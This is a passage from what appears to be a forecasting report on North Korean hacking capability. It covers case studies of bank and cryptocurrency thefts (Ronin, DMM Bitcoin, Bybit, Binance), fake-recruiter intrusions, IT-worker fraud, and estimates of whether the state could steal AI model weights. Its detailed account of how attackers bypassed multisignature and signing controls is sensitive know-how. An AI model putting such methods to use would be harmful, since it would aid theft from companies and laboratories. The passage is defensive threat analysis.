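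SWIFT responded in 2016 by launching a Customer Security Programme. It required banks to take measures such as separating their SWIFT computers from the rest of their networks and using more than a password for logins, and to declare by the end of 2017 whether they complied. SWIFT also began to offer each bank daily reports of its messages through a separate channel, which made it harder for hackers to hide a payment by doctoring the bank's own records. In 2018 it added a service that could flag or hold unusual payments before they left. The Philippines extended its money-laundering law to casinos in 2017.

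These measures closely match the weaknesses in the Bangladesh case, but they probably explain only part of North Korea's shift from banks to cryptocurrency. The last SWIFT theft in the indictment took place in February 2019, and North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts have since grown into the billions of dollars, which suggests that the measures worked. But the hackers had already taken $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company on 15 December 2017, before the deadline for the first declarations to SWIFT. They attacked Bancomext less than a month later, and for more than a year they robbed both banks and cryptocurrency companies. In August 2020 US agencies warned that North Korean hackers had resumed attacks on banks after a lull.

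Even without new rules, the thieves had good reasons to change targets. The receiving banks returned the African bank's $104.1 million before SWIFT's programme could have had much effect, so the thieves already knew how easily a bank transfer could fail. Stealing cryptocurrency avoided most of that problem, and the price of bitcoin rose more than tenfold during 2017. The three cryptocurrency thefts in the indictment brought in $112 million. The hackers had tried to steal more than eight times as much from Bangladesh Bank but got only $81 million. US authorities later seized only about $1.9 million of the stolen cryptocurrency.

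The attraction of cryptocurrency therefore explains the timing better than SWIFT's controls do, though the controls probably made returning to banks less appealing. No public testimony from North Korean planners confirms this. The list ends in 2019, but that is weak evidence that bank thefts stopped, because the indictment includes only cases that prosecutors chose to charge, and a bank that recovers its money has little reason to publicise the attack.

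## Cryptocurrency thefts from Ronin to Binance

No other bank can stop a cryptocurrency payment, so thieves mainly have to obtain valid signatures. Victims and investigators have published enough about four large thefts, from Ronin, DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and Binance, to show how North Korean hackers carried them out, from deceiving the first employee to making the last transfer.

### Ronin, March 2022

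Sky Mavis, a games studio in Vietnam, built a blockchain called Ronin for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and the much larger Ethereum network through a bridge, which held their deposits on Ethereum. The bridge released money when five of nine computers, called validators, had signed the transaction.

Sky Mavis said that its staff faced constant phishing on social networks and that the hackers had deceived one employee. The news site The Block reported in July 2022 that a fake company had approached this employee, a senior engineer, on LinkedIn, held several rounds of interviews and sent a generous job offer as a PDF containing spyware. The hackers then moved through Sky Mavis's network and took over the four validators that the company ran itself.

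The hackers still needed a fifth signature. In November 2021, when the game had more players than its systems could handle, Sky Mavis had asked for help from the Axie DAO, a separate body that supported the game and ran its own validator. The DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, and the hackers used it to get the last signature. An intruder in one company's network could therefore reach five of the nine validators, which made the five-of-nine rule weaker than it had looked.

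In two transactions on 23 March, the hackers withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar). Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The stolen funds were worth about $540 million on the day of the theft and more than $600 million by the time Sky Mavis discovered it, because the price of ether had risen.

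### DMM Bitcoin, May 2024

The hackers reached DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, through Ginco, the company that supplied its wallet software. According to the FBI and Japanese police, a hacker posing as a recruiter contacted a Ginco employee on LinkedIn in late March 2024. The hacker sent the employee, who had access to Ginco's wallet management system, a pre-employment test that contained a malicious script.

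From mid-May, the hackers used stolen session cookies, small files that let a website recognise a user who has already logged in, to impersonate the employee in Ginco's unencrypted communications system. Later that month, a DMM employee requested a legitimate transfer. Investigators say the hackers probably altered the request to send the coins to themselves.

DMM noticed the theft of 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million, on the day it happened, 31 May. In December the exchange announced that it would close and transfer its customers to a competitor.

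### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large stock of ether in a cold wallet that required several people to approve each payment. The wallet's software came from Safe, whose multisignature wallets are among the most widely used on Ethereum. The approvers read the details of a payment on Safe's website, then signed with hardware devices that held their keys. The keys never left the devices, so the hackers looked for a way to change what the approvers signed.

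On 4 February 2025 a Safe developer ran a software project that contained malware and was disguised as a stock-market investment simulator. Safe investigated with Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, and reported that the developer was one of very few employees with elevated access to its systems. The hackers had removed their malware from the developer's computer and deleted its command history, which made this stage of the attack hard to reconstruct.

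Safe kept its website in a cloud account protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. After each login, the developer's computer stored a token that identified the session to the cloud provider. Anyone who copied the token could act as the developer until it expired, and Safe required a new login only every 12 hours. The hackers first entered the account on 5 February. They tried to register their own authentication device to get more lasting access, but failed. They then had to work within the developer's sessions, so their activity followed the developer's working hours. Multi-factor authentication did not keep the hackers out, but it made them dependent on one infected computer.

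The hackers spent about two weeks exploring the account. On 19 February they altered the code of Safe's web page. The new code was active only for payments from Bybit's wallet and from one other address, which the hackers had probably set up for testing. This made Safe's other customers less likely to notice something wrong, and it means that the hackers had chosen Bybit as their target by then.

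Two days later Bybit began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one it used for daily business. The altered page showed the approvers the transfer they expected, but sent a different instruction to their devices, which did not display it in an easily readable form. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. The approvers had authorised a change to the wallet's program that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers emptied it of about 400,000 ether and some related tokens, worth nearly $1.5 billion, and restored Safe's original web page about two minutes later.

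Zhou told the New York Times that a colleague phoned about half an hour after the approval to say that the ether was gone. It took longer to find out whose systems had failed. Safe at first said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its website. But five days after the theft, two security firms working for Bybit reported that they had found the altered code in files saved by the approvers' browsers. A public web archive had also happened to copy the page on 19 February. Safe then confirmed the intrusion. Without those copies, investigators could easily have concluded that the hackers had broken into Bybit itself.

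Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, publicly criticised Safe's explanation as vague. He asked how the hackers had got into the developer's computer, and how that computer could affect a Bybit account.

North Korean hackers had used false displays before the Bybit theft. In October 2024 they took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending platform, after infecting its developers' computers. The screens showed harmless transactions while the signing devices received malicious ones. WazirX said its staff also saw one payment and signed another when it was robbed in July 2024. At Bybit, the hackers did this without infecting any of the company's own computers.

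### Binance: five months of preparation

Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November, five days after losing about $6.34 billion. It traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the team that runs its wallets, whom it calls Engineer A, searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of a program used to install such tools. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that the hackers had put this copy in an advertisement, which appeared above the genuine program in the search results (The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*, 2026).

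Binance detected the intrusion, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. But the hackers had already learned what Engineer A did and who else worked on the wallets. The same source told Reuters that only a limited number of Binance engineers have direct access to wallets, so this information was valuable. The hackers may not have been looking for Engineer A and may have been lucky in who clicked, because an advertisement can reach anyone who searches for the product.

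In September someone posing as a project director approached another employee, Software Engineer B, through a genuine job-hunting platform where his profile mentioned his work at Binance. A supposed human resources representative interviewed him by live video and shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos to win his trust. The next interviewer claimed to be the chief executive of the company, which did not exist. Near the end of that conversation, the interviewer told Engineer B to download an assignment to his work computer (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The malware ran while he was setting up the assignment.

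Binance's security software did not detect the malware. Binance called it "zero-day malware", but seems to have meant only that detection tools did not yet recognise it. The details Muncaster gives do not suggest that the hackers exploited an unknown software flaw. Engineer B downloaded the malware himself, and it then disguised itself and replaced part of a legitimate development tool. Writing new malware is usually much easier than finding a new flaw, so a forecaster who takes "zero-day" to mean such a flaw could overestimate the skill the theft required.

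The hackers now had access to a computer inside Binance, but apparently not one belonging to the wallet team. On 20 October, working from Engineer B's computer, they used an internal AI tool to take control of two more machines. One belonged to Engineer A, the victim of the June download, and the other to Engineer C, who wrote wallet software.

Neither Muncaster nor The Korea Times explains how the tool gave the hackers control of other people's computers, and Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them. Zhao's question to Safe, about how one developer's computer could reach so far, also applies to Binance. Looser staff permissions may be part of the answer. Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee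 Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). Binance has also rebuilt the internal tool and its access controls since the theft. Both facts suggest that the tool had access to more than it needed, though the permissions Yi He mentioned may not be the ones the hackers used.

The hackers found a stored credential on Engineer A's computer that allowed its holder to deploy software on Binance's systems. Binance had changed the engineer's credentials in June, so this one was presumably newer. The June response had removed the hackers' access, but Engineer A still had the same job, which required the same kind of access.

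Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake interviews, malicious browser extensions and fake video-conferencing applications. If the September interview was the only other attempt, the company stopped 57 out of 58, or 98 per cent, and still suffered the largest theft on record. The true percentage is uncertain because Binance cannot count attempts it never noticed, but the figure is one of the few public indications of how often North Korean hackers fail.

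### Binance: the night of 29 October

Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the hackers logged on to Engineer C's computer. They used the credential stolen from Engineer A to deploy their own program, which gave them access to the signing service. They could then create transactions outside the normal withdrawal process, and the service signed them.

As with ordinary withdrawals, no person had to approve these payments. The wallet at the centre of the theft had processed more than 31 million transactions (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). Binance is so large that even its hot wallets held billions of dollars.

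The timetable below combines Binance's times with those of Blockaid, a security firm that was monitoring the blockchain. Blockaid's analysis appears in Chinese translation in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05–20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP to the hackers; other wallets send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP | Binance |
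| Soon afterwards | An internal alert reports large transfers; a hot wallet then sends 18,270 bitcoin | Binance |
| 20:24 | About $2.5 billion leaves Binance's main Ethereum hot wallet in one transaction | FintecDaily |
| By about 20:36 | Ten more hot wallets on four networks send money to the same address | FintecDaily |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, is complete | Binance |
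| 00:10 | Binance cancels the hackers' control of the Ethereum wallet | Binance |

Binance noticed the theft within minutes, but the hackers had already taken almost $400 million and went on to take $1.4 billion in bitcoin, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. Including the $2.5 billion from the Ethereum wallet, they took $4.3 billion in the first 19 minutes, about two thirds of the total loss.

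The Ethereum transfer was technically the most unusual part of the theft. Until May 2025, an Ethereum account could do only what its key signed, one transaction at a time. Since then, an account's owner has also been able to delegate control to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The hackers got Binance's signing service to approve a delegation to their own contract, which could then move money out of the wallet without going through Binance's withdrawal system.

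This is why the transfers continued after Binance suspended withdrawals. The suspension closed the company's own payment system, but the delegation was recorded on Ethereum and stayed in force. Binance had to send further transactions to cancel it, and one of its own safeguards slowed this down. The wallet used multi-party computation, in which several machines hold parts of a key and sign together, so that a thief cannot steal the whole key from any one of them. Binance's staff therefore had no single key with which to cancel the delegation at once, and had to devise a special procedure during the attack.

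The delay probably cost much less than the thefts in the first few minutes. The last transfer was worth only about $7 million at that week's prices, about 0.1% of the total, and the hackers had submitted it earlier. News reports nevertheless emphasised that the hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance and its partners later froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

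### How accounts of the Binance theft changed

Early reports of the theft were wrong or incomplete on several points. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published at 02:23 on 30 October, suggested that the hackers might have compromised one engineer's laptop. Binance now says they took over three engineers' computers, in addition to the one it replaced in June. Greig reported that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said within days that investigators had found "additional points of breach" and that the hackers' tools had destroyed themselves and their traces as they ran. Some of the evidence may therefore be permanently lost.

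On the night of the theft, Blockaid wrongly concluded that the hackers had copied the wallet's private key, and it put the loss at $5.5 billion or more. The mistake is understandable, because the blockchain records only whether a signature is valid, and a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as one from a hijacked signing service. Binance said from the start that it had found no evidence of a stolen key. It would have an interest in denying that it had lost one, but its account also fits the fact that the wallet had no single key to steal.

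In an early account, TRM Labs said that the hackers had moved about $6.36 billion in about 20 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *币安63亿美元被盗，源头竟是一台工程师笔记本* (2026). The times given by Binance and Blockaid show that most of the money, but not all of it, left in that period.

This account could change again, because Binance calls its report initial and expects independent firms to review the findings. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance hired Mandiant, Verichains and SlowMist in November to examine its security. Mandiant and Verichains had both worked on the Bybit investigation. Until outsiders confirm it, the account of the June download and the September interview depends mainly on Binance's own statements.

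### Bitget, September 2026

About five weeks before the Binance theft, hackers took $387 million from another exchange, Bitget. Its chief executive blamed North Korea. Donnelly wrote on 30 October that Bitget had lost its money "the same way" as Binance, whose own systems had signed the hackers' transactions.

If that is right, the hackers may have tried their method on Bitget before using it on a target that yielded 16 times as much. But Donnelly wrote four days before Binance described the fake interview, the AI tool and the stolen credential, so the comparison can cover only the final stage, in which an exchange signs transactions that the hackers have created. It is not evidence that the hackers got into Bitget through a false recruiter or an engineer's computer.

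The proceeds of the two thefts were mixed together, which is firmer evidence of a connection but does not show what methods the hackers used. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about counting Bitget as a second, independent example of the Binance method.

### What the thefts have in common

| Theft | Way in | What the hackers abused at the end | First known contact or access to theft | Time until the victim noticed | Sum |
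|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | Engineer at Sky Mavis | Four validators and an old signing permission | Unclear | Six days | About $540 million |
| DMM Bitcoin | Employee of a supplier, Ginco | A legitimate transfer request, probably altered | About two months | Same day | $308 million |
| Bybit | Developer at a supplier, Safe | The web page on which staff approved payments | 17 days | About half an hour | Nearly $1.5 billion |
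| Binance | Engineers at Binance | The signing service | Almost five months from the June download, one to two months from the September approach | Minutes | $6.34 billion |

The hackers got in through people every time, and at DMM Bitcoin and Bybit those people worked for a supplier. Most were engineers or developers, who have access to important systems and have to download and run unfamiliar code for work, so a coding test or a new tool does not look suspicious to them. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without making them less useful.

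The victims could have known about the method. In April 2022, shortly after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Ronin theft, US agencies warned that North Korean hackers were sending fake job offers to technical staff at cryptocurrency companies. Engineer B fell for such an offer more than four years later. The similarity between the cases may be slightly exaggerated, though, because investigators treat a fake recruiter as a sign of North Korean involvement and could more easily miss a North Korean theft that began another way.

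At Ronin, the hackers took control of keys that Sky Mavis held on its own systems. At Bybit and Binance they did not need to obtain the keys, and the same was probably true at DMM Bitcoin. None of the published accounts describes the hackers breaking any cryptography, whether to calculate a private key or to forge a signature.

The victims' own systems approved the transfers. Ronin, Bybit and Binance had all divided control of their money so that one stolen key could not release it. Ronin required approval from five validators, Bybit required approval from several people, and Binance split its key between machines. In each case the hackers found a way around the division. One company's network gave them access to five of Ronin's validators, all of Bybit's approvers relied on the same web page, and Binance's machines jointly signed whatever the signing service sent them.

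The Binance method also had a much smaller precedent. In July 2023 hackers stole $37 million from CoinsPaid, a payments company. *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026) lists this theft among TraderTraitor's. CoinsPaid said that an employee had installed malware during a fake job interview. The hackers learned to imitate the company's legitimate payment requests without obtaining its private keys. Hackers used a broadly similar approach to steal about 170 times as much from Binance, in large part because Binance held more money.

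AI laboratories do not have signing services, but some of their systems, such as the servers that run a model for customers, have standing permission to read the weights. Those systems, and the engineers who can deploy software to them, are the closest equivalent to what the hackers used at Binance. The comparison ends once the thieves have that access, because someone stealing weights would still have to get a very large file out of the laboratory.

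## Estimating skill, manpower and patience

Most steps in the cryptocurrency thefts required no rare technical ability. False recruiters, tampered downloads and stolen logins got the hackers into companies that controlled billions of dollars. But North Korean groups have also carried out operations that few criminals could manage, and an estimate of their skill based on the thefts alone would leave those out.

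### Routine and rare skills

Ordinary criminals deceive employees, tamper with software and steal logins every day. A competent gang could also write malware that security software does not yet recognise, such as the program that infected Engineer B's computer at Binance. The large North Korean thefts stand out more for how well the hackers studied each victim. They wrote programs to fit how individual banks kept their payment records, and at Binance they learned which engineers ran the wallets and what the signing service would accept. Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft* reports that the security firm CertiK has seen fewer but more precise attacks in recent years, aimed at the most valuable targets. The hackers' ability to study a victim would be more useful against an AI laboratory than their knowledge of Ethereum.

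One theft in April 2026 took more technical work. LayerZero, whose software verifies transfers between blockchains, said the hackers corrupted the verification by taking over enough of the servers that supplied its data, according to BeInCrypto's *LayerZero Ties KelpDAO Exploit to Lazarus Subgroup TraderTraitor* (2026). They did not need a flaw in LayerZero's own protocol or access to its keys.

The use of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, is stronger evidence of unusual ability. In August 2024 Microsoft reported that North Korean hackers had exploited one in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, to attack people in the cryptocurrency business. Victims only had to open a web page. The hackers then used a flaw in Windows to escape the browser's protections and install a rootkit, a program that hides deep in the operating system. Microsoft had fixed the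 Windows flaw six days before it noticed the attack, and Google fixed the Chromium flaw two days afterwards. Microsoft was highly confident that the hackers were North Korean, but only moderately confident that they belonged to the group it calls Citrine Sleet.

Also in 2024, the Russian security company Kaspersky found that Lazarus had used a different Chrome zero-day on a website advertising a fake online tank game, and other researchers reported that the group had exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows.

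Brokers and researchers sell flaws like these, so North Korea may have bought some of them. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop such an attack on Chrome. It also lists finding individual zero-days and having direct access to many of them as separate attack vectors. The 2024 cases show that North Korea can obtain zero-days one at a time, but they are too few to show that it has a large stock.

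The 3CX compromise required a different kind of ability. 3CX makes telephone software that, by its own count, some 600,000 companies used. In March 2023 security firms discovered malware in the official version of its desktop program. Mandiant traced the intrusion to a 3CX employee who had installed X_Trader, a discontinued program for financial traders, on a personal computer. Hackers had tampered with X_Trader too, and through it they stole a 3CX login from the employee's computer. They then entered the company's network and reached the machines that built its software. Mandiant said it had never seen one software supply-chain compromise lead to another.

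The hackers could have attacked a huge number of 3CX's customers, but Kaspersky found their more capable second program on fewer than ten computers and noted that they were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. They may not have been looking for 3CX when they tampered with X_Trader. If so, the case shows how well they could exploit access they had gained by chance, as they later did with Engineer A's download at Binance.

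Mandiant attributed the 3CX compromise to a group it calls UNC4736. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the same group, also known as Citrine Sleet, stole about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, on 1 April 2026. The thieves relied mainly on deception, posing as a trading company. The Record reports that they urged one Drift contributor to download an application that may have been malicious. Investigators linked the case to the 2024 theft from Radiant Capital partly because the thieves had reused some of their false identities.

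Different security firms' names for a group do not always cover exactly the same people. But if these attributions are right, a group that could use a Chrome zero-day and compromise two software companies in succession later chose to spend months winning people's trust. Its method at Drift is therefore weak evidence of what else it could have done.

### How many people North Korea could assign

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000 people in North Korea's cyber forces. South Korea's defence ministry estimated 6,800 in its 2022 white paper, and the country's intelligence service later estimated about 8,400. The estimates are close, but the two governments share intelligence and have not publicly explained how they counted. The totals include spies, saboteurs and support staff as well as thieves.

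Investigators have not published the number of people behind any of the large thefts. Prosecutors named three hackers in the second case against Park Jin Hyok, which is only a minimum. The number of simultaneous operations is more informative. On 31 March 2026 hackers put malware into Axios, a free component that programmers build into many applications. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google blamed the North Korean group UNC1069. UNC4736 robbed Drift the next day, and TraderTraitor attacked LayerZero on 18 April. A single small team is unlikely to have carried out all three operations in 19 days.

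A rough calculation suggests that the successful thefts occupy only a small part of the workforce. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team lists 40 thefts over 21 months. If each took two months of work, about four would have been under way at any time (40 × 2 ÷ 21 = 3.8). Ten people on each theft would total about 40, and even 100 on each would total fewer than 400. The real number must be higher, because failed attempts also need staff and the list is missing some thefts.

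North Korea could therefore probably assign 100 people to attacking an AI laboratory and continue robbing exchanges. It is much less certain that it has 100 more people with the right skills. The estimates of total strength do not show how many of the 7,000 or so could have carried out the Binance theft, which matters more here than the total.

AI may also make headcounts less useful. According to Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026), the South Korean security firm Genians said in August 2026 that it had found evidence that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up tools for running AI models on its own computers. KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* reports that the group had also collected software that could help automate attacks and sort through stolen material. Genians' finding does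 not measure how much work these tools save.

### IT workers under false names

North Korea has another workforce that could help a thief get inside a company. Thousands of North Korean men trained in software development live in China, Russia and elsewhere, where they use American identities to get remote jobs at American and European companies, according to Fortune (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike told the magazine that this activity doubled in 2025.

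Most of these workers report to a different agency from the hackers. According to samczsun's *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, most belong to the Munitions Industry Department, which is responsible for the nuclear missile programme, rather than to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The estimates of North Korea's cyber forces may therefore not include them.

Their main purpose is to earn wages. In October 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over a scheme that affected more than 70 American companies. Federal agents seized about 187 devices and searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. These are homes where accomplices keep employers' laptops running so that a worker abroad appears to be in the United States. The indictment covers 2019 to about July 2025 and puts the proceeds at roughly $3 million, according to Prokerala's *US busts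 North Korean IT network, 14 charged* (2026). That averages about $43,000 per company over six years. The Binance theft brought in about 2,000 times the scheme's total proceeds. The defendants are American and Chinese nationals, so the indictment is better evidence about the scheme's helpers than about the number of North Koreans involved.

The security firm Nisos watched one North Korean cell of about 22 people from late 2024 to September 2025. It counted more than 166,000 job applications and at least 76 offers, according to Recruiting Headlines' *North Korean Cell Infiltrates U.S. Job Market With 167,000 Fake Applications*. On average, each member sent about 7,500 applications and received more than three offers, or roughly one offer for every 2,200 applications. The workers had help from AI, including in interviews, according to Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on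 AI and US Laptop Farms*.

Conant and Tilley (2025) studied a larger sample for the identity-management company Okta in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*. They linked more than 130 false identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. They were less confident in their figure that at most one candidate in ten went on to another interview. They also expected their sample to cover only a small part of the scheme.

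The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says that some North Koreans employed by cryptocurrency projects have passed information to state hackers, and in several documented cases have directly helped to rob their employers. For an AI laboratory, such cooperation would be more dangerous than the scheme's usual fraud, in which workers only collect wages. A worker without access to the weights could still tell hackers which colleagues had it, and the hackers who attacked Binance spent months obtaining that sort of information.

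### Contacts with AI companies

North Korean job applicants have already had interviews at AI companies. Conant and Tilley found a marked rise since mid-2023 in their interviews at organisations that develop or use AI, including companies that work only on AI. They thought the workers were probably just following the growth in AI jobs. They did not name the companies or report that anyone had gained access to a model. In June 2025 a suspected North Korean applied to be an AI architect at Nisos, a security firm, which spotted the deception and described it in *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026).

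Other hackers target the applicants themselves. In November 2025 the security firm Validin discovered a fake recruitment website that imitated leading brands to infect the computers of job seekers, including AI researchers. Validin's *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) distinguishes this operation from the IT-worker scheme because its victims are real people looking for real jobs. CNN's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (2025), recorded in the AI Incident Database, describes one advertisement for a product manager working on Anthropic's Claude and reports that the hackers wanted lasting access to applicants' computers before the applicants joined a company. The advertisement is not evidence of an attack on Anthropic, but a laboratory cannot monitor the computer of someone it has not yet hired, and the 3CX compromise began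 on an employee's personal computer.

The Axios malware ran on one of OpenAI's systems, which is the closest publicly known contact between North Korean hackers and a leading laboratory. An automated process for preparing OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded the tampered version of Axios on 31 March 2026. The process had access to the certificate that identifies a program as OpenAI's, which a thief could have used to make malware look genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process ran its steps. The company replaced the certificate anyway and said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or intellectual property.

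OpenAI was probably not the intended target. Security firms found the malware at many other organisations, and SecurityWeek notes that UNC1069 is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. The incident shows that a group looking for money can end up inside a laboratory's software by accident. It would then have to decide whether to go further or sell the access.

North Koreans also seem to be customers of AI companies. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that had used its models to prepare fraudulent job applications. It could not determine the users' nationality, but their behaviour matched the IT-worker scheme.

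None of these cases shows an attempt to steal weights. They suggest that North Korea has many opportunities to approach an AI laboratory, but they provide much less evidence about whether it intends to steal from one.

### How long the hackers wait

The hackers took between 17 days and about a year to complete the thefts whose durations have been published. The shorter figures for Bitget, LayerZero and Binance come from SEAL, an alliance of security researchers who help victims of cryptocurrency theft.

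| Target | Start of the interval | Time until the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | First emails to staff | About a year |
| Drift, 2026 | Start of the campaign | Six months |
| Binance, 2026 | Tampered download in June | Almost five months |
| Binance, 2026 | Intrusion in September | Eight weeks |
| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | False recruiter's first message | About two months |
| Bitget, 2026 | Intrusion | Six weeks |
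| LayerZero, 2026 | Intrusion | Six weeks |
| Bybit, 2025 | Malware on the Safe developer's computer | 17 days |

The median for the seven targets is about two months, whichever figure one uses for Binance. Some of the intervals include the time the hackers spent winning a victim's confidence, while others begin only once they were inside. Dwell time, measured from first access, would be shorter for DMM Bitcoin and probably for Drift.

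Each interval is only a minimum estimate of the hackers' patience. They robbed Bybit after 17 days because by then they could, and nobody knows how much longer they would have waited. The Bangladesh Bank and Drift thefts show that they can keep an operation going for six months to a year, although the delay in Bangladesh may not have been entirely deliberate.

The Binance case is better evidence of determination, because the hackers lost their first foothold in June and came back. CoinsPaid says hackers spent about six months on various failed attacks against it before the fake job interview succeeded in 2023. A laboratory that removes an intruder should therefore expect another attempt.

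Hackers who want information may stay much longer. RAND notes that most advanced intruders, a category that includes state spies, remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Someone who copies weights could stay and wait for the next model, because copying may not reveal the intrusion the way emptying a wallet does.

### What 58 attempts can tell a forecaster

Binance counted 57 blocked North Korean attempts in 2026, and one more succeeded. A simple calculation shows how such persistence helps an attacker. If a company stops each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all 58 is *p*⁵⁸.

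| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance of stopping all 58 |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 99.8 per cent | about 90 per cent |

A company that stops 98 per cent of attempts will therefore probably fail to stop an attacker who tries 58 times. RAND's ratings are likewise for single operations, and RAND warns that the combined chance of success rises with the number of attempts.

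A company can reach the required figure more easily with several layers of defence. If the first layer stops 98 per cent of attempts and later layers catch nine in ten of the intruders who get through, the company stops 99.8 per cent overall. At Binance, the later layers failed to find the intruders in about eight weeks.

Binance's true rate is very uncertain. With one successful attack in 58 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for *p* runs from about 91 per cent to 99.96 per cent. The chance of stopping all 58 attempts would be below 1 per cent at the bottom of that range and about 98 per cent at the top. Binance is also a biased example because it published its count after a record theft. Companies that stopped every attempt have had less reason to publish theirs.

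Attempts are clearly not independent, and assuming that they are can mislead in either direction. Binance may well have counted the June intrusion as a blocked attempt, but what the hackers learned from it helped them in October. If attackers learn from failure, later attempts become more dangerous and the formula underestimates the risk.

Attempts against one company also face the same defences, which has the opposite effect. Suppose half of companies are sound and stop every attempt, while the other half have a hidden weakness and stop 96 per cent. The average is still 98 per cent, but the chance that a given company stops all 58 rises from 31 per cent to 55 per cent, because the failures are concentrated in the companies with the weakness. A company can't tell which kind it is from a run of blocked attempts unless the run is very long.

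The count of 57 also mixes crude attempts with careful ones. A malicious browser extension aimed at thousands of people is much easier to stop than two live interviews prepared for one engineer. Binance may stop nearly all the crude attempts and a much smaller share of the careful ones.

It is also unclear what Binance counted as an attempt. Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Try to Get Hired at Binance Every Day* suggests that false job applications alone would exceed 57 in a year, so Binance presumably left most of them out. The formula can show how high a success rate a defender needs against a persistent attacker, but it should not be used with Binance's figures to make a forecast for an AI laboratory.

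### North Korea's place on RAND's scale

Most of the recorded thefts fit within OC3, RAND's class for teams of up to ten professionals working for several months. In the Bybit or Binance operation, ten people could plausibly have posed as recruiters, written the malware and studied the victim's systems. Both operations took less than half a year, and neither is known to have involved a zero-day in the strict sense. This is an inference from the methods, since we have no figures for staff or spending.

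The case for OC4 rests on North Korea's wider record. This class allows 100 people, a year and the protection of a state. The hackers worked on Bangladesh Bank for about a year while attacking other banks. Their government does not hand them over for trial, several groups can operate at once, and its cyber forces number in the thousands. The Chrome attacks and the 3CX compromise show rarer technical skills. An OC3 team could perhaps have bought one zero-day, but at RAND's example price that would have used half its $1 million budget. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so each further operation costs much less.

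The thieves' simple methods are only weak evidence against this placement. Using a zero-day can destroy its value, as happened when Google fixed the Chromium flaw within two days of Microsoft's discovery. A sensible thief tries a fake interview first and saves the zero-day for targets where deception fails, so the thefts show only the minimum skill the hackers have.

These cases also offer some weak evidence that the hackers had a limited stock of advanced tools. Binance held billions of dollars, and dozens of attempts to get in had failed, so it was surely worth a zero-day if the hackers had a suitable one. With a large stock of such tools, they might have avoided months of effort at Binance and dependence on one developer's login sessions at Safe. They may simply have judged that deception would be enough, but the record gives no reason to assume their reserves were unlimited.

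An OC5 rating for North Korea is hard to support. That level allows 1,000 people, about one in seven of North Korea's estimated cyber personnel, and a budget of up to $1 billion, more than the country allegedly spends each year on all its cyber operations. Stolen money could ease the budget constraint, but it could not quickly buy the access that the strongest intelligence services have built up over decades. No public case shows North Korea with such access.

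North Korea could therefore almost certainly mount an OC3 operation against an AI laboratory. If its leaders gave the target high priority, there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that it could mount an OC4 operation, and perhaps a 5 per cent chance that it could mount an OC5 operation. These figures are judgements based on the cases. They concern only ability, so they would apply even if North Korea had no interest in weights. Evidence that it had found several major zero-days itself, or had intercepted communications abroad on a large scale, would justify raising the OC4 and OC5 estimates.

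## Turning a theft into a gain: laundered money and usable weights

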